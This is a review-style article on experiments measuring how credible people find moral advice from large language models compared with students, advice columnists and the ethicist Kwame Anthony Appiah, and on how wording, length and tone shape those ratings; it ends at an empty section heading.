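# How people judge the credibility of AI moral verdicts and AI neutrality

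## What it means to find a moral verdict credible, and how it is measured

A moral verdict is a statement that an act is right or wrong, or that someone should do it, with or without reasons. Since the early 2020s, people have taken such verdicts from chatbots as well as from other people and books, and researchers have studied how credible they find the chatbots' answers. Most of these studies are experiments in which volunteers read moral advice, rate it or its author, and sometimes give their own opinion on the case.

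The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). A developer trains such a model on a vast amount of text until it can predict which words are likely to come next, then trains it further to give useful replies to requests. The best-known chatbot of this kind is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Because human writing is full of praise, blame and counsel, a model trained on it can produce moral advice without anyone programming in a moral theory. Users ask chatbots moral questions as well as questions about tax and recipes. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, give the example of a parent who wants to know whether it is wrong to lock a four-year-old in her room during a timeout. They add that some requests raise moral questions implicitly. A list of recommended cars, for instance, reflects how much weight, if any, is given to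 the environment.

Philosophers were discussing artificial moral advisors, meaning AI systems that help people make moral decisions, well before chatbots became common. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) surveys the proposals, which range from software that corrects a user's biases, through Socratic questioning, to systems that make the decision for the user. It also describes a standard worry that, because an LLM's advice is generated from statistical likelihoods in language, it is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of talk that is indifferent to whether it is true. That worry is about the quality of the advice, whereas credibility is how believable a verdict or its source seems to a person, which may not match the quality of the advice.

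### Quality, trust and uptake

In their experiments, Landes and colleagues used a dilemma in which someone agrees to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that an online buyer will pay $300. They also used two pieces of advice about it written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One was to sell to the uncle, because keeping the promise shows integrity and his gratitude will bring more satisfaction than the money. The other was to sell to the online buyer, because the extra $100 could go towards education or newer technology and the uncle will probably understand.

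Suppose a participant reads the advice to sell online. A researcher can ask her how good the advice was, which measures perceived quality, or how good, moral or useful raters say a piece of moral text is. The researcher can also ask how trustworthy the advisor seems, which measures trust, a person's stated willingness to rely on an advisor. Finally, the researcher can ask what the seller should do and compare her answer with what she thought beforehand. This measures uptake, which is how far her own judgment or intention has moved toward the advice.

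These are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. A participant who already thought the uncle should have the laptop may call the advice to keep the promise excellent and not change her view at all, because she already agreed with it. Another may distrust the advisor and still change her mind. Landes and colleagues quote a satirical headline about the worst person you know making a great point, which describes a familiar experience.

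Uptake is also ambiguous because a person can adopt a view by trusting its source or by accepting a reason for it. A student who hears from a physicist that matter has more than four phases believes it because the physicist seems to know. A commuter who wants a downhill mountain bike drops the idea when a friend reminds him that his ride to work is five flat, paved miles, a reason that would persuade him whoever offered it. Both examples come from Landes and colleagues, who allow that the two processes often mix. Moral deference is like the physicist case: a person adopts a moral view because someone else holds it, without having weighed the reasons. Many philosophers think this is a poor way to form moral beliefs because it stunts moral understanding or is inauthentic. Two participants could therefore shift by the same amount on the laptop question, one because of the reasons and the other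 out of deference, and an ethicist might welcome the first shift but regret the second.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the early 1950s, the Yale psychologists Hovland, Janis and Kelley traced a source's credibility to expertise and trustworthiness, by which they meant the lack of a motive to lie. Researchers now often apply a later account, from management studies, to LLMs. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Predictability is not enough for trust, since employees hide bad news from a boss who always punishes the person who brings it.

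In Mayer and colleagues' model, how trustworthy someone seems depends on three perceptions. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so people may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important client. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the other party sticks to principles you find acceptable. Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor at work to show why all three are needed. An employee will hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who has no particular attachment to her, even one who knows the profession thoroughly and has a spotless reputation. A kind mentor who does not understand the company can do her serious harm. The model also includes the trusting person's own propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any information about the other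 party.

The concept of ability applies fairly easily to a machine, since users can judge it by reading a few answers. Benevolence is harder to apply, because a chatbot may sound caring but a company runs it. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them.

Integrity is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge someone's integrity by whether their past actions are consistent, what others say about them, whether they seem to care about justice, and whether their words match their deeds. A family friend who advises keeping the promise to the uncle has kept or broken promises before, and the seller may know about some of them. A chatbot that only gives advice has almost no deeds to compare with its words. A more basic problem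 is that the 1995 definition covers only a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition", and people differ on whether a chatbot does.

Mayer later turned to AI with Singh in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. They keep the three factors but argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness in isolation from the organisations around it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes questionnaire answers harder to interpret. A participant who gives a chatbot four out of seven for integrity might be rating the tone of its advice, the conduct of the company behind it, or AI in general. Parashou counts the 1995 model among the most influential in research on trust in LLMs, but notes that frameworks of this kind were never meant for interactions as fluid as those with LLMs.

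Another option is to start from research on trust in automation, which already concerns machines. Factory operators trust a control system for its reliability and performance, and they learn its limits through training. Gulati and Oliver doubt that this fits chatbots either. People respond to a chatbot's fluency and apparent empathy, and may come to feel that it knows or cares, with little evidence of how often it is right. Some questionnaires try to cover both kinds of trust. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a study of robots as moral advisors, used one that gives separate scores for capacity trust and moral trust, so a participant can rate a robot as competent without rating it as good. All such questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, not whether it deserves that trust.

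### The moral Turing test

Before LLMs existed, philosophers had proposed a way to test machines on morality without first settling what morality is. They modeled it on Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. As Stahl describes it in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, an observer exchanges written messages with a human and a computer and has a limited time to work out which is which. If observers fail often enough, the computer has shown that it can imitate a person.

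In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics. In their moral Turing test, the conversation is limited to morality, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance. Philosophers who disagree about what ethics requires can still agree on whether an interrogator told the machine from the human. Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a variant in which the interrogator reads descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, instead of holding a conversation.

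In both versions, a machine can fail because its answers are too good. For example, a human might answer the laptop question with "you promised, so stick to it", while a machine explains what the uncle is relying on, acknowledges that $100 matters, and suggests telling him about the other offer. An interrogator may spot the machine at once because its answer is better, and under the original rule the machine then fails. To fix this, Allen and his co-authors proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge decides which set of responses is more moral instead of guessing which came from the machine. The machine passes if its responses are judged at least as moral as the human's.

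Critics have objected to the whole family of tests. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that the tests examine only talk about actions or descriptions of them, not conduct, since a person can correctly say that helping others is good without ever helping anyone. Stahl argued that moral reflection requires understanding meaning, which requires a physical existence in the world, and that computers lacked both. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, has defended the test, and the debate was still ongoing in 2025.

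These objections concern whether passing would make a machine a moral agent. They matter much less when the comparative test is used to study credibility, because the aim is then to measure the raters' opinion of the text. The test's name can still lead readers to infer too much from a pass, which means only that a particular group of raters judged the AI's answers at least as moral as those of a particular group of humans.

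### Four experimental designs

Researchers mostly use four designs, and results from different designs can seem to contradict each other when the experiments measured different things.

In a blind comparison, participants are not told whether a human or an AI wrote what they are reading. For the laptop case, they might see two short answers side by side, one by a student and one by an LLM, and say which they agree with more and which seems more virtuous. Aharoni and colleagues used this method with other cases to keep people's preconceptions about computers out of the ratings. GPT-4's answers were at first far longer than the students', which could have revealed their source, so the researchers capped them at 600 characters. Afterwards they asked participants to guess who had written the passages. The options were several kinds of student and "some other source", so that the question itself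 would not suggest AI.

A blind comparison tests how people judge the text alone. It does not show how they react when they know an AI wrote it, as chatbot users normally do. The result also depends on whose answer the AI's is compared with. An LLM that does better than an undergraduate on one moral question may not do better than a professional ethicist.

In studies of labelled text, researchers keep the words the same and vary the source label, a true or false statement that the text comes from an AI or from a human. Half the participants read the advice to keep the promise under ChatGPT's name, and half read it under a person's. If participants are randomly assigned to the labels, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the label. But the comparison depends heavily on who the person is. Landes and colleagues introduced their human advisor as having a PhD in philosophy, so they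 compared an AI with an expert, not an ordinary friend.

Studies that present the same text as written by either an AI or a human cannot show whether AIs write better advice. They can show that advice influences people, if participants who read advice to keep the promise and those who read advice to sell online give different answers about what the seller should do. But without participants' earlier answers, or a group that read no advice, researchers cannot tell which piece of advice changed participants' answers.

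Another approach is to ask participants, before they see any advice, whether they would rather put the laptop question to an AI or to a person. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on AI advisors, treats soliciting advice and using it as separate steps with separate causes, and the choice of advisor concerns only soliciting. Researchers can use this choice to look for algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over machine advice of equal or better quality, but they need separate evidence on quality, such as a blind comparison. A participant may pick the human because they expect better advice, and if the human's advice really is better, the choice reveals no aversion.

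People who choose an adviser in advance may also change their minds once they see the advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes people who said they preferred human ethical advice but became less reluctant about AI advice after seeing it. This design therefore partly measures people's general view of AI. According to the same article, that view is that machines are fine for data-driven decisions but doubtful for moral ones.

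The remaining design records a participant's judgment before and after the advice, and it is the only one of the four that measures change within a single person. Landes and colleagues used a slider from −50 (sell to the online buyer) to +50 (keep the promise to the uncle). Let *d* be +1 for advice that favours the uncle and −1 for advice that favours the buyer. Uptake is then

*u* = *d* × (judgment after − judgment before).

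A participant who starts at +20, reads the advice to sell online and ends at −5 has an uptake of −1 × (−5 − 20) = 25 points. A negative figure would mean she had moved away from the advice. Someone who starts at +50 and reads the advice to keep the promise cannot score above zero, however convincing she finds it.

People who answer the same question twice may shift for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as having had longer to think. Comparing groups that received opposite advice removes any shift the groups share, but participants may still follow the advice to please the researcher, and moving a slider is not the same as making an actual sale. Researchers also can't tell from the size of *u* whether participants deferred to the advice or weighed the reasons for it. To find out, they have to vary the reasons, for instance by giving some participants the full argument for the online buyer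 and others only the recommendation to take the $300.

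## Blind comparisons of AI moral judgments with those of laypeople and ethicists

Aharoni and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic attempt at the comparative moral Turing test when they ran it on GPT-4. Other teams have since made blind comparisons, and raters have usually judged the AI's text as good as the human text or somewhat better. The size of the gap depends a good deal on whose writing the AI's text was compared with, and the best-known results all concern models that are now old.

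### Students and other laypeople

Aharoni and colleagues took their human passages from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. The students read ten short descriptions of someone breaking a rule and explained in a few sentences why the act was or was not wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as shooting a dog, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters then picked the best student answer for each act. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer for each, so the selection favoured the students.

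In one of the acts, a man robbed a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The chosen student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote about the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and added that the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. Both condemned the robbery, so a rater who preferred one passage preferred it for its reasons or its wording.

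The researchers recruited US adults to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and the final sample was 286. For each pair of passages, participants answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous, by choosing one passage or "no preference". Choosing GPT-4's passage counted as −1, choosing the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0. Over the ten pairs, a participant's score on each question could range from −10 (always GPT-4) to +10 (always the student).

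| Quality | Median score |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | −3.0 |
| Rational | −2.0 |
| Participant agrees with it | −2.0 |
| Trustworthy | −1.0 |
| Virtuous | −1.0 |
| Better person | −1.0 |
| Fair | −1.0 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |
| Emotional | 0.0 |
| Biased | 0.0 |

The first seven differences were statistically reliable and the last three were not. In terms of Mayer and colleagues' three factors, GPT-4's lead was widest on qualities close to ability, narrower on those close to integrity, and absent on compassion, the quality closest to benevolence. Aharoni and colleagues compare this pattern to that of psychopaths, who are said to know moral language without feeling the emotions behind it. The comparison seems strained, because participants found GPT-4 no less compassionate than the students.

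The overall score, which averages a participant's scores on all ten qualities, had a median of −1.40. On a scale that goes down to −10, this is a modest lean. A participant who never chose "no preference" would reach it by picking GPT-4's passage 5.7 times in ten on average and the student's 4.3 times. Yet the reported effect size is large, at *r* = −0.64. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far they lean in either direction and then checks how lopsided the ranking is. The effect size is the test's *z* score divided by the square root of the number of participants:

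*r* = *z* / √*N* = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64.

This figure is large when most people lean the same way, even if each person's preference is slight. If all 286 participants had chosen GPT-4 on one more pair than they chose the student, the median would be only −1, but *r* would also be −1, its strongest possible value. The result is therefore best read as a small preference that many people shared. It was stronger for the moral transgressions than for the conventional ones. Aharoni and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4 gave more impartial and nuanced justifications than the students did.

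When asked who had written the passages, only seven participants named a non-human source, while 153 said undergraduates. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right, and 80% got more than half right. Success ranged from 82% for the passages about trying on a shirt in a store to 58% for those about setting a fire, the only pair on which participants did not reliably beat chance.

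GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants recognized its passages by their quality. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length, at 70% each, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, also attributes the higher ratings to style.

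In work published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and the Allen Institute for AI asked 501 US adults to rate moral explanations by other participants and by GPT-3.5-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often.

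*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) broke moral reasoning into parts, whereas the studies above asked for general impressions of a text. The researchers put 12 cases from earlier research to six LLMs and 22 laypeople, who had to identify the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best lay answer to each case. Then 590 raters compared answers two at a time and said which "participant" had done better on each part.

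No model did worse than the laypeople on any of the five parts. GPT-4o did best, with a reliable lead on four of them, though on forming a clear conclusion only Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, beat the laypeople. To measure the leads, Kilov and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many pairwise contests into a strength *β* for each contestant. The probability that contestant *i* beats contestant *j* is

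P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ))).

The largest lead any model had over laypeople on any part was GPT-4o's 0.33 for identifying relevant features, on a scale where laypeople's strength is set at zero. This lead implies that GPT-4o would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay answer, close to the 57% implied by the overall score in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment.

### Advice columnists and a professional ethicist

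Professional advice columnists should be harder to outperform than undergraduates. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) used five randomly chosen questions from each of ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. GPT-4 answered all 50 in June 2023, without being asked to be empathetic. Each of 402 online participants then read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, and judged which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better.

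Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers on all five. But those answers were about twice as long as the columnists', averaging 281 words against 142, so Howe and colleagues ran a second survey with 400 participants in which they told ChatGPT to write no more than the columnist had. Participants again preferred ChatGPT's answers on all five. About 73% chose ChatGPT's answer as the better one and about 69% as the more empathetic, based on calculations from the second survey's test statistics.

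The result on empathy differs from what Aharoni and colleagues found for compassion, possibly because the tasks differed. Their passages explained why a stranger's act was wrong, whereas a reply to an advice-column letter addresses someone with a problem, which gives more opportunity to show sympathy.

The two experiments also differ on whether people can identify the AI's answers. In Howe and colleagues' surveys, 54% and then 49% of participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer, no better than guessing. Those participants had seen only one pair of answers, while Aharoni and colleagues' participants were reading ten pairs for the second time and had more chances to notice patterns in GPT-4's writing. Professional columnists may also write more like GPT-4 than undergraduates do. Even after preferring ChatGPT's answers, most of Howe and colleagues' participants said they would want a human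 to answer a question of their own (77% in the first survey and 85% in the second).

Two other teams used only The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. In their second study, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's advice scored higher for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference in nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critical review of research that uses LLMs as stand-ins for people, describes GPT-4o's ratings as only slightly higher.

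A model may do well on a published dilemma because its training data included the dilemma and Appiah's answer to it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the dilemmas in Dillion and colleagues' study may predate GPT-4o's training cutoff. For their own first study, run in autumn 2023, they used 20 dilemmas that had appeared in the column after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its answers would be similar in style to his.

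Some of their participants saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Ratings did not differ reliably between the two sources. The AI's advice scored an estimated 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in the AI's. This makes it unlikely that participants found Appiah's advice more useful by much more than a quarter of a point.

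The other participants saw both pieces of advice for each dilemma and chose the more useful one. They chose the AI's 57% of the time, with a confidence interval from just over 50% to about 64%. Most of this preference came from laypeople. The researchers had recruited 100 of them online and split them between the two tasks, and those who made choices picked the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. A panel of 69 MBA students at the Wharton School picked the AI's advice 51.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. In the blind condition of a later experiment by the same team, laypeople chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time.

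GPT-4's lead over Appiah was thus much smaller than its lead over the ten columns. This may be because a philosopher gives better advice than the average columnist, or because Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Appiah, whereas in Howe and colleagues' surveys it wrote in its own style. Neither team varied the human adviser and GPT-4's style separately, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more.

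### Whether the raters can judge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objects to the comparison itself. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may, for legitimate reasons, have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. He concludes that it would be a mistake to treat the average opinion of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's judgment. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI gives better moral advice than an ethicist, but it is weaker against claims about credibility, which concern what casual readers think.

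Meincke and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by enrolling 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Seventeen responded, six by rating advice and eleven by choosing between two pieces. The eleven chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time. With so few people, the confidence interval is very wide, from about 34% to 75% when converted from odds to percentages. The data are therefore consistent with experts preferring Appiah's advice two times out of three, or GPT-4's three times out of four.

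The panel's results make it unlikely that experts of this kind see at once that the AI's advice is inferior and nearly always choose Appiah's, but they cannot show that experts consider the two equally good. The tight interval for the usefulness ratings adds little, because it pools all three panels and includes only six experts. Pastors and moral philosophers may also look for different things in advice, and the panel is too small to show whether they do.

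*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* describes a blind comparison in a neighbouring field, psychological advice. Licensed mental health clinicians rated advice by GPT-4 and by the experts who write for a Swedish newspaper column. They rated GPT-4's advice as comparable or better and could not tell which was which, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

Raters can still guess a hidden source and adjust their ratings accordingly. This probably did not affect Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, where almost no one thought of a machine before the researchers mentioned one. It could matter more in Dillion and colleagues' studies, whose participants often identified the AI's text. If they suspected an AI while rating and lowered their ratings for that reason, the published scores understate how much they liked the text itself.

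Kilov and colleagues came closest to testing whether lay raters recognise moral expertise. In a second experiment, they added answers by professional philosophers with expertise in moral philosophy, again keeping the best answer to each case. The 586 raters did not reliably rank the philosophers above the laypeople on any of the five parts. On average, about 73% of those who judged the same comparison agreed on the winner, so they were not choosing at random.

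The researchers take this as a sign that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers on these cases. The selection may have helped the laypeople, because each lay answer was picked from a larger pool than each philosopher's. But the result also fits Marcus's suspicion that untrained readers miss what an expert adds. If so, matching Appiah in the eyes of lay readers is less impressive than it sounds, because a thoughtful layperson might do it too. Distinguishing these explanations would require a much larger panel of expert raters than anyone has yet used for moral advice.

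### Messier cases and newer models

Kilov and colleagues' second experiment also exposed a weakness in the earlier comparisons. Cases in ethics research tend to omit irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that make clear what is at stake. They may also be in the models' training data. For the new experiment, the researchers took a collection of unpublished stories, used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language, and had a moral philosopher choose 12 in which the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones.

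On these cases, no model beat the laypeople at identifying the morally relevant features, and three did reliably worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a strength of −0.35, meaning it would beat a lay answer in about 41% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash would win about 45% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 about 47%. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o1 were level with the laypeople. Once the features had been identified, none of the six models differed reliably from the laypeople in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

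The cases were both new and messier, so it is hard to know which change made the models do worse. Either way, the result limits how far the earlier findings apply to ordinary use, where people describe their problems in their own words and do not always know which details matter. Newer models also do not always get better ratings, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the newest of the six and did worst.

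That warning matters because the best-known results are out of date. They come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2022 to 2024, and even the newest model in Kilov and colleagues' experiments is from early 2025. Most research on more recent models has addressed different questions or used different judges.

The nearest equivalent, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compares ways out of a dilemma. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees read dilemmas with two options and wrote two more. One was a compromise between the original options, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone whose interests had been left out. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did the same for the 164 dilemmas that had human-written alternatives. The models' proposals generally did better in pairwise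 comparisons and expert evaluations, but there was a trade-off between how well constructed a proposal was and how practical it was.

Choi and colleagues also had people choose what to do from all four options. Participants chose one of the added alternatives 60.4% of the time when a human had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The comparison is rough because the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, but it gives no sign that people were much more drawn to GPT-5's ideas. When 15 LLMs made the same choices, they picked an added alternative 41% of the time if a human had written it and 82% if GPT-5 had. That gap is a reason for caution about using LLMs in place of human raters.

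Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, did use an automated judge, but for a narrower task. They had models write checklists of the considerations a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and compared these with checklists by professional philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, captured 86%, so this measure barely separates strong models from weak ones. It also doesn't show whether a reader would be convinced, and no human readers scored the checklists.

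In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a recent model, but they knew whether they were rating an AI or a person. They discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, either with GPT-5.5 or with another participant. They rated GPT-5.5 as more trustworthy and its advice as better by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference. In Meincke and colleagues' first study, usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. However, the human advisors wrote only about 65 words per conversation, compared with GPT-5.5's 525, so the wider gap may be due as much to the human advisors as to the newer model.

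## How wording, length and tone affect the ratings

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, so participants who preferred it may have liked its reasoning, its tone or just the amount it wrote. Blind comparisons remove the source label but still have a milder form of this problem, because a single rating covers a passage's length, vocabulary and tone as well as its moral argument.

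### The dispute over GPT-4's style

In *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a November 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, Warren, Nichols and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lead to the way it writes. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise the reply in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, writing that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features can predispose people to see an AI as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are properties of a text that affect how readers process it, such as how common its words are or how complex its sentences are.

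Aharoni and Nahmias, two of the original researchers, replied in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the original article for the idea that sophisticated wording and structure may shape how intelligent a model seems. The two sides may therefore agree that style matters and disagree mainly about how much of the preference it explains.

In the original experiment, Aharoni and colleagues removed some differences in style. They corrected the grammar of both sets of passages and deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began with one. They also varied the line spacing to make differences in length less obvious. But they kept GPT-4's vocabulary and did not match the lengths exactly, because they wanted participants to read the kind of answer that users normally get. They added that style and content may be hard to separate even in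 principle, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means.

The two passages about the armed robbery illustrate this. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, but in the description he only holds the man at gunpoint. GPT-4's appeal to the passerby's rights is more formal, but it also gives a different reason, under which the threat is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. We can't tell from the ratings whether people preferred GPT-4's vocabulary or its reasons, because the passages with one also had the other.

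### Moral, positive and caring language

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that GPT-4o's advice used more moral language and more positive language than Appiah's, and that this partly explained its higher ratings.

An answer that often mentions fairness and respect may get higher ratings because it sounds more moral, whatever it recommends, but it may also do a better job of naming what is at stake. Positive language is harder to defend as a sign of moral insight, because a columnist sometimes has to tell a reader that they behaved badly. GPT-4o's lead over Appiah was slight, so any part of it that wording doesn't explain must be small too.

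A caring tone can produce larger differences, at least in ratings of compassion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by a version of GPT-4, and rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto. The average rating was 4.08 for the AI's replies and 3.47 for the volunteers'. The AI's lead was larger for bad experiences (0.71 points) than for good ones (0.51). This matters for moral advice, which people usually seek when something has gone wrong.

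To find out why people rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, the researchers asked 58 people in the last experiment to rate how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. The AI scored higher on all three, especially caring (3.24 against 2.69). These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in compassion. This explanation is less informative than it looks, because the researchers defined caring partly as expressing empathy, which is close to what the compassion questions measured.

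The comparison may also have favoured the AI, because the volunteers had trained for telephone calls rather than writing, and the article describes no attempt to match the length of the replies. The experiments show that onlookers find an AI's written sympathy convincing. None of the participants was judging a moral verdict, so the experiments don't show that this sympathy would make them believe what the AI said about right and wrong.

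Liew and colleagues looked more directly for a link between liking a chatbot and thinking it moral. They gave 758 people moral dilemmas and asked them to imagine seeking advice from a chatbot. People who found chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also tended to rate them as more moral, meaning better able to tell right from wrong and judge accordingly. This fits the idea that people infer moral competence from likeability and intelligence. But the survey collected all the ratings at the same time and the advice was imaginary, so people with a favourable view of AI may have given high scores throughout.

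In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher named Zhang, who studied chatbots' tone in moral dilemmas, says that an AI's trustworthiness depends on whether its tone fits the situation. The warmest or most professional-sounding AI is not necessarily the most trustworthy, according to Zhang.

### Separating style from content

Howe and colleagues controlled the length of the answers in their second survey. Judging from the test statistics, about 77% of participants still chose ChatGPT's answer as the more complete one, the widest margin on any of the five questions. Length alone therefore cannot explain the preference. ChatGPT may have fitted more points into the same space, or participants may have mistaken orderly prose for thoroughness.

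In *A moral Turing test* (2026), 153 participants read justifications written by people and by GPT-3.5. How much they agreed with a justification varied with its length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and words about costs and benefits. These features mix style with content. Typing errors have no bearing on whether a justification is sound, but words about costs and benefits probably do, because they indicate what kind of argument the writer is making.

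Researchers could separate the two more directly by crossing them. Take a student's short answer to the laptop question, "you promised, so stick to it", and a chatbot's longer one, which also considers the uncle's position and the $100. The researchers would write each set of reasons twice, once in the student's plain style and once in the chatbot's polished style, and compare the ratings of the four versions. Let *R*(*c*, *s*) be the average rating for content *c* in style *s*, where *h* stands for the human's and *a* for the AI's. The effect of style is then

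*S* = ½[*R*(*h*, *a*) − *R*(*h*, *h*)] + ½[*R*(*a*, *a*) − *R*(*a*, *h*)],

and the effect of content is

*C* = ½[*R*(*a*, *h*) − *R*(*h*, *h*)] + ½[*R*(*a*, *a*) − *R*(*h*, *a*)].

Of the four versions, an ordinary blind comparison includes only the human's reasons in the human's style and the AI's reasons in the AI's style. The gap between their ratings is *R*(*a*, *a*) − *R*(*h*, *h*), which equals *S* + *C*. If the AI leads by one point, its reasons might account for the whole lead, or its style might add a point and a half while its reasons are half a point worse than the human's.

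It is hard in practice to rewrite a passage without changing its argument. A polished version of "you promised, so stick to it" might say that a promise is worth keeping even when doing so is hard, which adds a consideration the student never mentioned. Someone would have to check that both versions gave the same reasons.

Meincke and colleagues came close to one part of this design by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah. If the imitation worked, they were comparing *R*(*a*, *h*) with *R*(*h*, *h*), the AI's reasons with the human's in roughly the same style. The near-tie would then mean that lay readers found GPT-4's reasons about as good as Appiah's or slightly better. But GPT-4 had only one sample reply to work from, so it probably didn't reproduce everything about Appiah's style, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants were judging the advice's substance and delivery together.

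In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who read both pieces of labelled advice were less likely to favour the AI than people who chose between a human expert and an AI without reading any advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than most, and included one about moving unattended beach gear. When the researchers reread the advice, they noticed that Appiah had told the letter writer clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. They noticed this after seeing the results, so it only suggests an explanation. Vagueness is a matter of both style and content, because vague advice is less pleasant to read and leaves the question partly unanswered.

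Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that raters respond to more than fluent writing. The models lost their advantage over laypeople on the messier cases, although they presumably wrote just as fluently there.

### Whether high ratings show good moral reasoning

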